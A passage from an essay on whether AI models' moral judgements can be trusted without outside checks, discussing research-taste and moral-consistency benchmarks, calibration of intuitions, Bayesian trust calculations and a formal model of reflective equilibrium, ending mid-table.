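The other result comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, against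 an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. All the other models, the lowest at about 41%, scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce.

Models resolved famous problems where a proof can be checked and did little better than chance where only opinion was available. But the two results differ in many ways besides whether the answers can be checked.

A mathematician can throw away failed proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given its model. A 9% success rate is impressive for problems of that difficulty, and the failures did little harm because nobody had to rely on them. An adviser whose moral answers were right 9% of the time would be useless, since nobody could pick out the good ones. TASTE counts every answer rather than only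 the successes. Part of the contrast therefore comes from people's ability to check answers and discard the failures, not from better concepts inside the model.

The models also used far more text on the mathematics, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, while answers in TASTE typically took a few thousand at most. Baig and colleagues found that effort mattered, with Fable 5 rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting. The models differed too. Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Baig and colleagues tested publicly available ones. djbinder's dozens of solved problems include some that people solved with heavy help from AI, so they don't show what models can do alone.

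A bigger problem is that the TASTE score measures whether a model agrees with the researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals are good. They also had trouble agreeing with one another. One researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time before the discussions and without selecting for confidence. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because one researcher had a clear preference. The models may have scored low in TASTE partly because they were unfamiliar with the tastes of ten people.

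The researchers could also discuss their scores with a partner and revise them, while each model had to judge alone. With only 92 pairs of proposals, luck matters too. If the study's 19 models had each tossed a coin for every pair, the best score would have been about 60% or higher roughly half the time. Fable 5's score probably isn't pure luck, because extra effort also helped when it had to score one proposal at a time. But the lowest score, about 41%, doesn't show that the model's judgement is worse than chance.

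Some of the models' faults don't depend on who is right about the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. These faults are good reasons to be cautious about models' judgement of research.

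Findings about research proposals are weaker reasons for caution about moral judgement, because whether a proposal would work is largely a factual question that people could answer by carrying out the research. A researcher who keeps backing failed projects will eventually notice. The comparison with research proposals supports Wei's claim that models do best where outputs are easy to check, but it includes no moral outputs. Success in mathematics doesn't seem to carry over to moral questions, since scores in mathematics and code don't predict performance on MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning.

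### Applying the rule to itself

The rule that only checkable concepts deserve trust depends on the concept "deserves trust". A proof assistant could derive the rule only from another premise about what people ought to trust, and no experiment can detect whether a concept deserves trust. If the rule applies to every concept, it applies to "deserves trust" too, so nobody should rely on a rule that depends on that concept.

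Defenders of the rule that only checkable concepts deserve trust could limit it to concepts learned by machines. They would then have to explain why people are exempt, since people also learned their moral concepts from others and nobody has calibrated those either. A better defence is that the rule has a good record as a policy, since people who waited for tests before trusting a bridge or a drug have generally done better than people who didn't.

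I think that is a good reason to want checks wherever people can get them. But the record comes from fields in which everyone could eventually see who had been right, because the bridge stood or the patients recovered. We can't tell from it whether ignoring concepts that nobody will ever be able to check would avoid many errors or throw away much good advice.

### What calibrates the eye doctor

Irikefe objects that ordinary eyesight would fail Cummins's test for intuitions. An eye doctor checks a patient's vision with a letter chart. To mark the answers, the doctor has to see the chart, so the test depends on the doctor's own vision. A second doctor may have tested the first, but that test depended on the second doctor's vision, and at some point somebody relied on eyes that nobody had tested. This breaks Cummins's condition that the correct answers must not come from a source that needs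 calibrating. Yet eye tests obviously work, so the condition must be too strict.

Even Galileo's telescope lacked an outside test for some of what it was used to observe. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that it was tested on towers and other objects on Earth but never on the mountains of the Moon. An opponent, Martin Horky, exploited this gap. Galileo's observations were good evidence only if the telescope worked the same way on distant objects in the sky.

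Brian Weatherson, another philosopher, still sees a difference between the senses and intuition despite this objection. People can use each sense to test the others, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could test one another. Irikefe replies that hearing and smell are uncalibrated too, so using them to test eyesight is like calibrating one thermometer against another that nobody has tested.

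I find this reply only half convincing. If a mercury thermometer and an electrical one agree at 50 different temperatures, their agreement is evidence that both are accurate, even if nobody has tested either. They work so differently that they would be unlikely to make the same 50 mistakes. Sight and touch support each other in this way, but a model's moral judgement and that of the people whose writing it learned from do not. Irikefe is right that every calibration starts from something uncalibrated, but some starting points are much better than others.

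Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard, which they call extrapolative calibration. It requires a set of cases on which the instrument is known to be reliable, and an account of how the instrument works that gives a reason to expect the same reliability elsewhere. Galileo could use the towers as his cases, but he also needed some reason to think that the telescope worked the same way when he pointed it upwards.

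Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophers could yet meet this standard. They saw no account that would extend the reliability of everyday judgements to the cases philosophers care about. They saw such an account for the judgements of experts and for judgements people reach after reflection, but no suitable set of cases to start from.

Irikefe thinks everyday judgements are a good enough basis for trust. People constantly judge whether acts are kind or cruel, and on Irikefe's account they use the same ability to judge a philosopher's invented case. Their reliability should therefore carry over if the case could easily happen in a world like ours. Winning a lottery is unlikely but could easily happen, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Splitting a person into two would require different laws of biology. Irikefe compares people judging ordinary but unfamiliar cases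 to chess players in a new position, who can usually make sense of it because the board and the pieces haven't changed.

Irikefe holds that experiments ultimately settle whether a particular case produces reliable judgements. In one such case, a man called Jones phones a hospital to ask about his wife, Mary. The hospital has a patient with that name, but she is a different woman, and his wife happens to be in another hospital. Machery and colleagues asked people in 23 countries whether Jones knows that his wife is in hospital. Between about 70% and 90% said he does not, which is the answer most philosophers would give.

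That result shows that the judgement is stable across cultures, although an earlier study of a similar case had suggested otherwise. It doesn't show that the judgement is correct. Irikefe also cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people who were more willing to push a stranger off a footbridge to save others were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account. The fairly weak correlation of 0.25 suggests that answers to invented dilemmas have some connection to the rest of people's moral thinking. But both measures came from questionnaires, and neither shows whether the footbridge answer is right.

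So Irikefe refutes the claim that no intuition can be calibrated, but the method still needs some moral judgements to start from. "It is cruel to burn a cat for fun" is about as secure a starting point as anyone could want. Someone who doubts all moral judgements won't accept even that one, but few people who ask a model for advice are that sceptical.

The account of the instrument is harder to give for a language model. Irikefe can argue that people use one ability for both everyday and unfamiliar cases, but a model might use a quite different rule that happens to give the same answers in everyday cases. A model that condemns every obvious case of cruelty in a test may have learned to recognise suffering, or it may have learned that stories with petrol and screaming usually end in condemnation. Its answer about a painless but degrading experiment on a patient with dementia would depend on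 which it had learned. Developers could try to find out by varying the cases or looking inside the network, but until they know, success on easy cases is weaker grounds for trusting a model than for trusting a person.

A check also doesn't help people who won't accept its result. The philosopher Avner Baz argues that everyday judgements are better anchored than philosophers' judgements because people who misjudge the world sooner or later run into the consequences. Irikefe answers with a survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. The Trump photograph was clearly half empty, but 15% of Trump voters said it showed more people, compared with 3% of non-voters. Counting is still a good check, but the survey shows that people can misapply even a concept as simple as "more people"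 when they could check their answer by looking again.

### What a missing check does to the odds

The most direct objection to the checkability rule is that a missing check isn't evidence of error. Suppose that a model's answer to some question has a 70% chance of being right. A check is available that wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones. If the answer passes, the chance that it is right becomes:

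(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.01) = 0.665 / 0.668 ≈ 99.6%

The chance that an answer is right, given that it passes the check, is the chance that it is right and passes divided by the total chance that it passes, whether right or wrong. If the answer fails, the chance that it is right drops from 70% to about 10.5%. If there is no check, the chance stays at 70%, so treating an unchecked answer as worthless confuses it with one that failed.

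The calculation assumes the 70% without showing where it comes from, and this is the strongest point in the rule's favour. In mathematics, developers can estimate such a figure from a checked sample, but for moral answers they would first have to assume that somebody else's answers are right. They may only be able to justify a range of 40% to 90%, and the table shows how much that uncertainty matters. The weak check in the last column accepts 60% of wrong answers because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Like the strong check, it rejects 5% of right ones.

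| Chance of being right before any check | After passing the strong check | After passing the weak check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98.4% | 51.4% |
| 70% | 99.6% | 78.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 93.4% |

If an answer passes the strong check, the model's initial reliability hardly matters, which is why mathematicians can accept a Lean proof from a system whose reliability they know nothing about. Trust in an answer depends almost entirely on that initial reliability when the check is weak or absent. A second language model that grades moral answers may well be a weak check, though nobody knows its error rates either.

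Without an outside test, people are uncertain both whether a particular answer is right and how often answers like it are right. That calls for more caution than a known accuracy rate of 70% would, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the answer is right to zero, or even to 50%. For some moral questions that chance is obviously high, and people don't need a test to be confident that a model is right when it condemns setting fire to a cat for fun.

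### Three policies

Someone who accepts the checkability rule might ignore models' moral outputs altogether. This would protect people from confident bad advice, and from a model that passes on the mistakes of the people who trained it. But it is hard to do, because models also make moral judgements when they answer requests that aren't about morality. A model applies a moral concept when it declines to explain how to poison a neighbour, and when it agrees to help a tenant write an angry letter to a landlord. If the warehouse worker asks only for the facts about reporting a colleague, the model still has to decide whether to mention the risk of injury or of retaliation first, and whether to mention the colleague's children at all. Developers could replace the model's judgement with fixed rules about what to refuse, but those rules would contain the developers' moral judgements, which nobody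 has checked either.

A more moderate policy is to use models for facts and leave values to people. In the forklift case, the model would estimate how often faulty brakes injure someone, and the worker would decide what one colleague owes another. This suits the first three steps of the argument. It works less well for the claim that the worker would lose "little" by reporting, since a model that calls the loss small has already made part of the moral judgement. Asking the model how likely the worker is to be dismissed, instead of how large the loss would be, would help to separate facts from values.

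However, people's moral judgements lack the same external check, so the rule can't explain why questions of value should be left to people. Quine's complaint was that people can test moral judgements only by their own moral standards. If a missing check disqualifies the model's view on whether to report the colleague, it disqualifies the worker's too. There are other reasons to leave the decision to the worker, who will have to live with it and can be held responsible for it. Those reasons would be just as good if models' moral outputs were easy to check. The worker can still ask a model for its view and weigh the answer as they might weigh a friend's advice.

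The remaining policy is to trust moral outputs by degree, according to how much is at stake and whether a mistake could be undone. Suppose that acting on an answer brings a benefit B if the answer is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and that p is the chance that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × L

With p at 70%, this holds as long as the loss is less than about 2.3 times the benefit. For an answer that has passed the strong check, the loss can be up to about 220 times the benefit. A 70% answer is good enough for someone wondering whether to apologise to a friend, because an unnecessary apology does almost no harm, but not for a hospital deciding whether to withdraw treatment from a patient who might recover. The model's answer deserves some weight in both cases. The hospital's doctors could use it to find an argument they had overlooked, and then judge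 that argument themselves.

I think this is the best of the three, but somebody has to decide how bad the loss would be, and that is often a moral judgement as well. When p is uncertain, it seems sensible to use a figure near the bottom of its range for decisions that can't be reversed. Reversibility also offers less protection in moral matters than in engineering. An engineer who chooses the wrong pump finds out when the cellar floods and can replace it. An employer who adopts an unfair rule for sharing out night shifts could change it any week, but may never notice that it is unfair, particularly if the staff who lose by it don't complain.

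The number of people who take the same advice matters too. If 1,000 employers each use their own judgement about night shifts, some will get it wrong, but their staff can point to other employers who handle them differently. If all 1,000 ask the same model, they may all adopt the same unfair rule, leaving staff with no fairer workplace to compare theirs with.

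## Consistency as a moral verifier

A consistency check tests whether several answers can all be right together. If a model calls an act wrong in one conversation and permissible in the next, at least one of those answers is mistaken. The check can reject outputs without assuming the right answer to any single question, so it looks like a promising substitute for a moral answer key, which nobody has.

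Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form. They wanted to find mistakes in models whose answers people can't mark, such as chess programs that play better than any human. Let x₁ to xₙ be questions and y₁ to yₙ their unknown right answers. A check needs a relation P among questions and a relation Q among answers such that:

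P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

A model is consistent by this check if, whenever relation P holds among the questions, relation Q holds among its answers. If P holds and Q fails, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail, it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect who had committed more crimes.

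They also tested the chess program Leela on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing. Its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, for only 0.6% of positions. But a search designed to find bad positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. A model can therefore pass a random set of checks and still have many undetected contradictions.

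The definition assumes that right answers exist, even if nobody knows them. A non-cognitivist who denies this about morality can't use a contradiction to prove that an answer is false. They can still object to the contradiction because, as Hare argued, like cases must get like verdicts.

### How much error a contradiction proves

Suppose someone gives a model 100 pairs of claims, each pair about a different situation. One pair might be "The worker ought to report the colleague" and "It is permissible for the worker not to report the colleague". If the question has an answer, exactly one of these is true. The model accepts or rejects each claim, giving 200 answers. When it accepts both claims in a pair, or rejects both, exactly one of its two answers is wrong. If it does this in 40 pairs, at least 40 of the 200 answers are wrong.

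More generally, if a share v of N separate pairs is inconsistent, there are at least vN wrong answers among 2N:

error rate ≥ vN / 2N = v/2

The pairs have to be separate. If a single answer belonged to all 40 inconsistent pairs, that answer might be the only mistake.

In the other 60 pairs the answers are consistent, but both may be wrong, because the model may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The total number of wrong answers could therefore be anything from 40 to 160. A model with a perfect score on this test, meaning no inconsistent pairs, could have anywhere from none to all of its 200 answers wrong.

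Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many errors a consistency check misses. They could do this because they used factual claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", whose answers were known. They took false claims that two models had both accepted and looked at how often both models had also accepted the true opposite, which exposed the mistake. The check misses an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which they call a "flip". After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that the check exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors.

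A system trained to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so almost all its remaining errors are flips, in which it gets both claims wrong. Rewarding a model for consistency may therefore make the check useless without making the model more accurate.

The v/2 bound also assumes that every question has a single right answer. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) addresses the same problem in courts. If the law leaves a case open, two judges can decide it differently without either making a legal error. The minimum error rate that the data can establish therefore depends on how many cases are open. For moral pairs, if a share d has no single right answer, the bound falls to (v − d)/2, or to zero if d is at least as large as v. If 40 of 100 pairs are inconsistent and at most 10 are open, at least 30 answers are wrong. If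 as many as 40 are open, the contradictions prove no errors. Using this bound requires an estimate of how many moral questions are open, and philosophers disagree about that too.

### The same dilemma told in different ways

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, separates three properties that people often confuse. Repeatability, which he calls consistency, means giving the same answer to the same question. Robustness means giving the same answer after a morally irrelevant change. Coherence means that when questions differ in relevant ways, the answers differ too but still make sense together.

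Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the first two. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Each model judged each original post three times, and the majority verdict became its baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts in 11 ways. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original posts but changed how they asked for the verdict.

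| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| One added or altered line meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Same story retold from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, which is separate from the user's | 22.5% |
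| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Some verdicts would have changed even without edits. On average, the three baseline runs were not unanimous in 8.3% of cases, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% change rate for small edits as noise. But the two percentages measure different things. When three runs split two to one, only one departs from the majority, so a fair comparison for a single new verdict is nearer 3%, and the small edits probably did have some effect.

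The last three rows come from a sample of 100 unedited posts, split equally among four verdicts given by GPT-4.1. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The sample therefore has a higher proportion of borderline cases than the full collection, and its figures probably overstate how often the wording of the instructions matters in ordinary use. The 55% figure is the least reliable because another model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

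Even so, many of the changes were serious. Of the verdicts that changed after a rewrite, 58% switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

### Who decides that a change is irrelevant

The rules of chess determine whether a mirrored board is equivalent to the original. Morality has no such agreed rules, so calling a change morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement. For example, suppose a story about someone who can rescue only one of two drowning people is edited so that one of them is the rescuer's sister instead of a stranger. A strict utilitarian thinks the change makes no difference, but most people think it does. A robustness check that required the same answer to both stories would count most people's view as an error.

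A story's point of view can also matter. Someone who describes their own quarrel has a reason to leave out their worst behaviour, so a listener may sensibly discount what they say, whereas a third-person story reads more like an established account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly change how intentional an act seems, or how close the people are, and that this can be morally relevant. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewritten dilemmas they checked preserved the core moral conflict, but they had to use moral judgement to decide what the core was.

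One of the posts came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. She asked him for tea, and he tried to talk her out of it. He ended the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. In one rewrite, he instead ends by declaring that he did nothing wrong, and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. He did the same things in both versions, so a check based only on his actions would count three inconsistencies. But someone could defend the models by arguing that a person who is willing to question himself is less at fault in a quarrel like this.

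Some checks need much less controversial premises. Hardly anyone thinks that a man's guilt depends on whether the model's instructions arrive in the user's message or the system message. The 22.5% of verdicts that changed when the instructions moved are better evidence of error than the 24.3% that changed when the story was retold. If every post in the sample where the instructions moved had a single right verdict, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so at least 11% of all the answers in that comparison were wrong.

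A consistency check can thus be external in a limited sense. It relies on a moral premise, but that premise may be far more widely accepted than the verdict being tested.

### Coherence across different cases

Testing coherence is harder, because the right answers may differ from case to case. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to reason within one school of ethics at a time: deontology, which judges acts by rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; or virtue ethics, which looks at character. Each model answered three versions of a scenario. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked pairs of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school.

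The figure is high, but the three versions raised slightly different moral tensions. A utilitarian can recommend a lie in one version and the truth in another if the consequences differ. Whether two such answers contradict each other depends on how the translator wrote down the reasons. Translating English into Lean has the same weakness.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, avoided free text by showing models two statements and asking which state of the world they would prefer. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a town receiving a very poor generator to it receiving an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the rungs.

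Each rung then competed 20 times against each of 30 unrelated statements, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. For one ladder and one outside statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇. The model passes if:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

If an excellent generator is better than a good one, it should beat any given alternative at least as often. A model's score is the share of its 3,000 sets of win rates that never fall. (Lazar's essay describes the score as the share of cases that break the rule, but the results he quotes there are the shares that obey it.)

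Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% when it could reason before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's score rose from 41.3% to 58.6%, and that of its smallest version, Nano, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. GLM-4.5 Base, a text predictor that has not been trained as an assistant, scored 10.1%. The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%.

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so they had not simply rejected the researchers' idea of what was better. A model could prefer rung five to rung four, yet choose rung four over an outside statement more often than it chose rung five over that same statement. The ladder test depends less on the tester's values than most robustness checks do, because the model itself usually accepts the order.

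A single odd choice among the 140 behind each set of win rates can be enough to make the set fail, but a set of seven equal win rates passes. A model that always picked whichever option came first would therefore produce a win rate of exactly half on every rung and score 100%. The tested models weren't doing that, since they could put the rungs in order, but Opus 4.6's average win rates were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its sets showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Flat results can be sensible, because a cure for cancer should beat every generator on the ladder. They can also mean that the model ignores a generator's quality whenever it compares the generator with something else, and the score treats both cases alike.

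Ajayi and colleagues also found lower scores for religion and personal freedom than for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. This explanation is plausible, but the three categories contain only one, three and four ladders, respectively. Nearly half of the ladders concern American politics or personal finances, so the study measures models' preferences more than their moral judgments.

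### When sameness looks like a fault

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem of too much consistency. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Language model judges sorted more than 600 answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying universal principles. The judges placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, while the researchers put only about 20% of human reasoning there. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

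Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without adapting to the problem. They write that a system which gives identical outputs to different inputs isn't reasoning about those inputs. But the models' stage scores were nearly identical, while their outputs were not. A person can appeal to human dignity in both the trolley problem and the Heinz case and still think carefully about each. Either good reasoning or empty rhetoric could produce a steady stage score, just as a steady verdict could be right or wrong. The judges were also language models, and their similar training may have rewarded them for using the same high-minded vocabulary.

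Another result looks more like a real contradiction. For most models, the stated justification broadly matched the choice. But some, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give top-stage justifications for choices the researchers thought belonged to lower stages. If a model argues that everyone's safety comes before loyalty and then advises the warehouse worker to protect the colleague, either the principle or the advice has to change, unless some further reason reconciles them.

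But the stages are a poor tool for finding such cases. Kohlberg meant them to classify people's reasons, and someone at almost any stage can decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. A choice therefore has no obvious stage, and the apparent mismatch may come from how the researchers assigned one. A better test would be to check whether the stated principle implies the choice.

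### The consistent egoist and the consistent bigot

A model could follow the principle that people should always do whatever benefits them most. It would advise the warehouse worker not to report the colleague if reporting would harm the worker in any way. It would give the same advice however the worker words the question, whichever message contains the instructions, and whether the worker is called Anna or Ahmed. Its justification would always match its choice, and its advice would change only when the benefits and harms to the person asking change. This model would pass every test of repeatability, robustness and coherence, but nobody would conclude from this that its advice is morally right.

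A second model might give verdicts based on the principle that the suffering of red-haired people doesn't matter. Changing the victim's hair from brown to red would change its verdict, so a tester could call it inconsistent. But that test assumes that hair colour is morally irrelevant, which contradicts the model's principle. The model could even meet Hare's requirement by applying the principle to its own users, so that their suffering wouldn't matter either if they had red hair. The tester is right about hair colour, but knows this from moral judgement, not logic.

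The ladder test gives a similar result. Suppose each higher rung describes less suffering for a group of red-haired people. If the model's choices don't depend on their suffering, its win rates are flat and it passes. If its choices favor more suffering, its win rates fall toward the top and it fails. It fails only because the people who built the ladder put less suffering at the top, and it would pass if the order were reversed.

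Improving such a model can even make it less consistent. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. When a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court makes fewer errors, but its judges disagree more. Similarly, suppose the bigoted model gives wrong answers to both claims in all 100 pairs, and further training corrects one answer in each of 40 pairs. Wrong answers fall from 200 to 160, but inconsistent pairs rise from 0 to 40, so a developer who looked only at consistency would undo the improvement.

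Contradictions still matter because they prove that something is wrong, and people can then reconsider the two answers or the principle behind them. But once a model has no contradictions left, a consistency check can't help any further to distinguish a good moral outlook from a coherent bad one.

### Why coherence still matters

The best case for coherence is Lazar's argument that it makes an agent's behaviour predictable in situations unlike those it trained on. This argument doesn't depend on coherence being a sign of truth. People will ask models about far more situations than anyone can test in advance, and if a model's answers in tested cases don't fit together, there is little reason to expect its next answer to fit with them. Ajayi and colleagues therefore treat coherence as one of two conditions for trusting an agent. The other is that its values are reasonable, which coherence can't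 establish.

Even bad values are easier to guard against when they are coherent. If an employer knows that a model consistently gives too little weight to the interests of part-time staff, it can stop using the model for decisions about them. If the model undervalues part-timers one week and night workers the next, depending on how the request is phrased, the employer can't work around the fault. But a coherent model with bad values will also apply them reliably in new cases, including many that nobody reviews.

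Fischman makes a similar argument about judges. Consistent decisions let people plan, even if something other than the law explains the consistency. Inconsistent decisions can also be unfair, because two equally guilty defendants may receive different sentences depending on who hears the case. The same applies to two employees who bring a model the same complaint. If it supports one and blames the other because their companies put the instructions in different places, one of them has reason to object, even if either verdict would be defensible on its own.

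The ladder study provides some evidence of how much predictability coherence provides. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the combinations of rung and outside statement, then used it to predict the model's choices in the rest. They scored the predictions on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% means the predictions perfectly separated the cases where the model chose the rung from those where it didn't. The average score was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the rungs.

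More coherent models were generally more predictable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. But GLM-4.5 Base reached 79.4% on prediction even though only a tenth of its win rates passed the coherence test. A model can therefore be fairly predictable without being strictly coherent. The predictions also concerned new combinations of familiar ladders and statements, so they don't show whether someone who has seen a model's choices about generators and taxes could predict its advice to a worker whose colleague is faking the brake checks.

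## Reflective equilibrium as a moral verifier

A consistency check doesn't show which of two conflicting answers to give up, and a bigot whose views are consistent can pass it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium, which might help with both problems. People reach this equilibrium when they have adjusted their judgements about cases, their general principles and their background beliefs until all of them fit together. Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

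### Rawls's method step by step

The first step is to choose the starting judgements. Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Such people know the relevant facts, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose by the answer. The warehouse worker's first reaction to the fake brake checks might not qualify, because the worker has to share a shift with the colleague, but the worker's judgement about an identical case at another firm might.

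Rawls also discarded judgements that people make hesitantly. Knight argues against this in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006) with an example. Two principles each imply a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone agrees with all ten of the first principle's verdicts, but without much confidence, and with only one of the second principle's, but with complete confidence. Rawls's rule discards the ten hesitant judgements before the principles are compared, so the second principle wins because only it has a judgement left in its favour. The one confident judgement may deserve to outweigh the ten hesitant ones, but Knight thinks the person should decide that by weighing them, which Rawls's rule prevents.

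The next step is to look for principles that cover the considered judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we can give up either one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) takes an example from Rawls. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just seems plausible, but it implies that a majority may justly suppress a minority's religion. Rawls kept the judgement that people have a right to freedom of conscience and gave up the principle. Conversely, an employer who has always given new staff the night shifts may accept the principle that everyone should take a turn at unpleasant work, and decide that the old arrangement only seemed fair because it was familiar.

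If the adjustment stops there, with principles matched to roughly the original judgements, the result is a narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which people consider every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it. They also bring in background theories, such as psychological findings about bias or economic predictions about a tax. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process.

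Background theories help justify a moral principle only if people have a separate reason to believe them. Suppose someone thinks that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this with the theory that people are never responsible for their choices. If they accept the theory only because it supports what they already thought about poverty, it gives that view no extra support. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which requires the judgements that support a background theory to be different from those that support the moral principle.

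Reflective equilibrium adds two things to a consistency check. First, the starting judgements are supposed to have some credibility of their own, which Cummins thought nobody could test. Views therefore gain no support from fitting together if nobody finds any of them plausible. Second, people decide what to give up by keeping whatever fits best with everything else. Mathematicians may justify some of their axioms in much the same way.

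### A formula for equilibrium

"Fits best" is vague, and critics have complained that almost anything could count. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded by building a version that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, each paired with its negation, and a list of which sentences imply which. The agent's commitments, C, are the sentences it accepts. A theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which are its principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from these principles, including the principles themselves.

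Three measures rate each combination of commitments and theory. Account (A) measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity (S) is higher when a theory derives more content from fewer principles. Faithfulness (F) measures how much of the agent's starting commitments, C₀, survives. The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

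The weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a measure of what is wrong:

- For account, x is the number of mismatches divided by N, the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation once. A commitment that the theory contradicts or leaves out counts as 1. A consequence of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted counts as only 0.3.
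- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by N.

Harman's two doctors provide a small case to try this on. Suppose an agent starts with three judgements:

- a: A doctor who can treat either one patient or five ought to treat the five.
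- b: A doctor must not kill five patients to save one.
- c: A doctor must not kill a healthy man to save five.

There are two rival principles. "Fewest deaths" requires people always to act so that as few as possible die. It implies a and b but contradicts c. "Never kill" forbids killing anyone to save others. It implies b and c but leaves a open, because treating the five doesn't involve killing anyone. With three judgements and two principles, N is 5.

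An agent who adopts either principle on its own has to give up one starting judgement, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. The agent can keep all three judgements by adopting both "never kill" and judgement a as principles, but systematicity falls to 0.96 instead. In each case the agent accepts exactly what the theory implies, so account is 1.

| Theory | Starting judgement lost | A | S | F | Z with the paper's weights | Z with the last two weights swapped |
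|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | c | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
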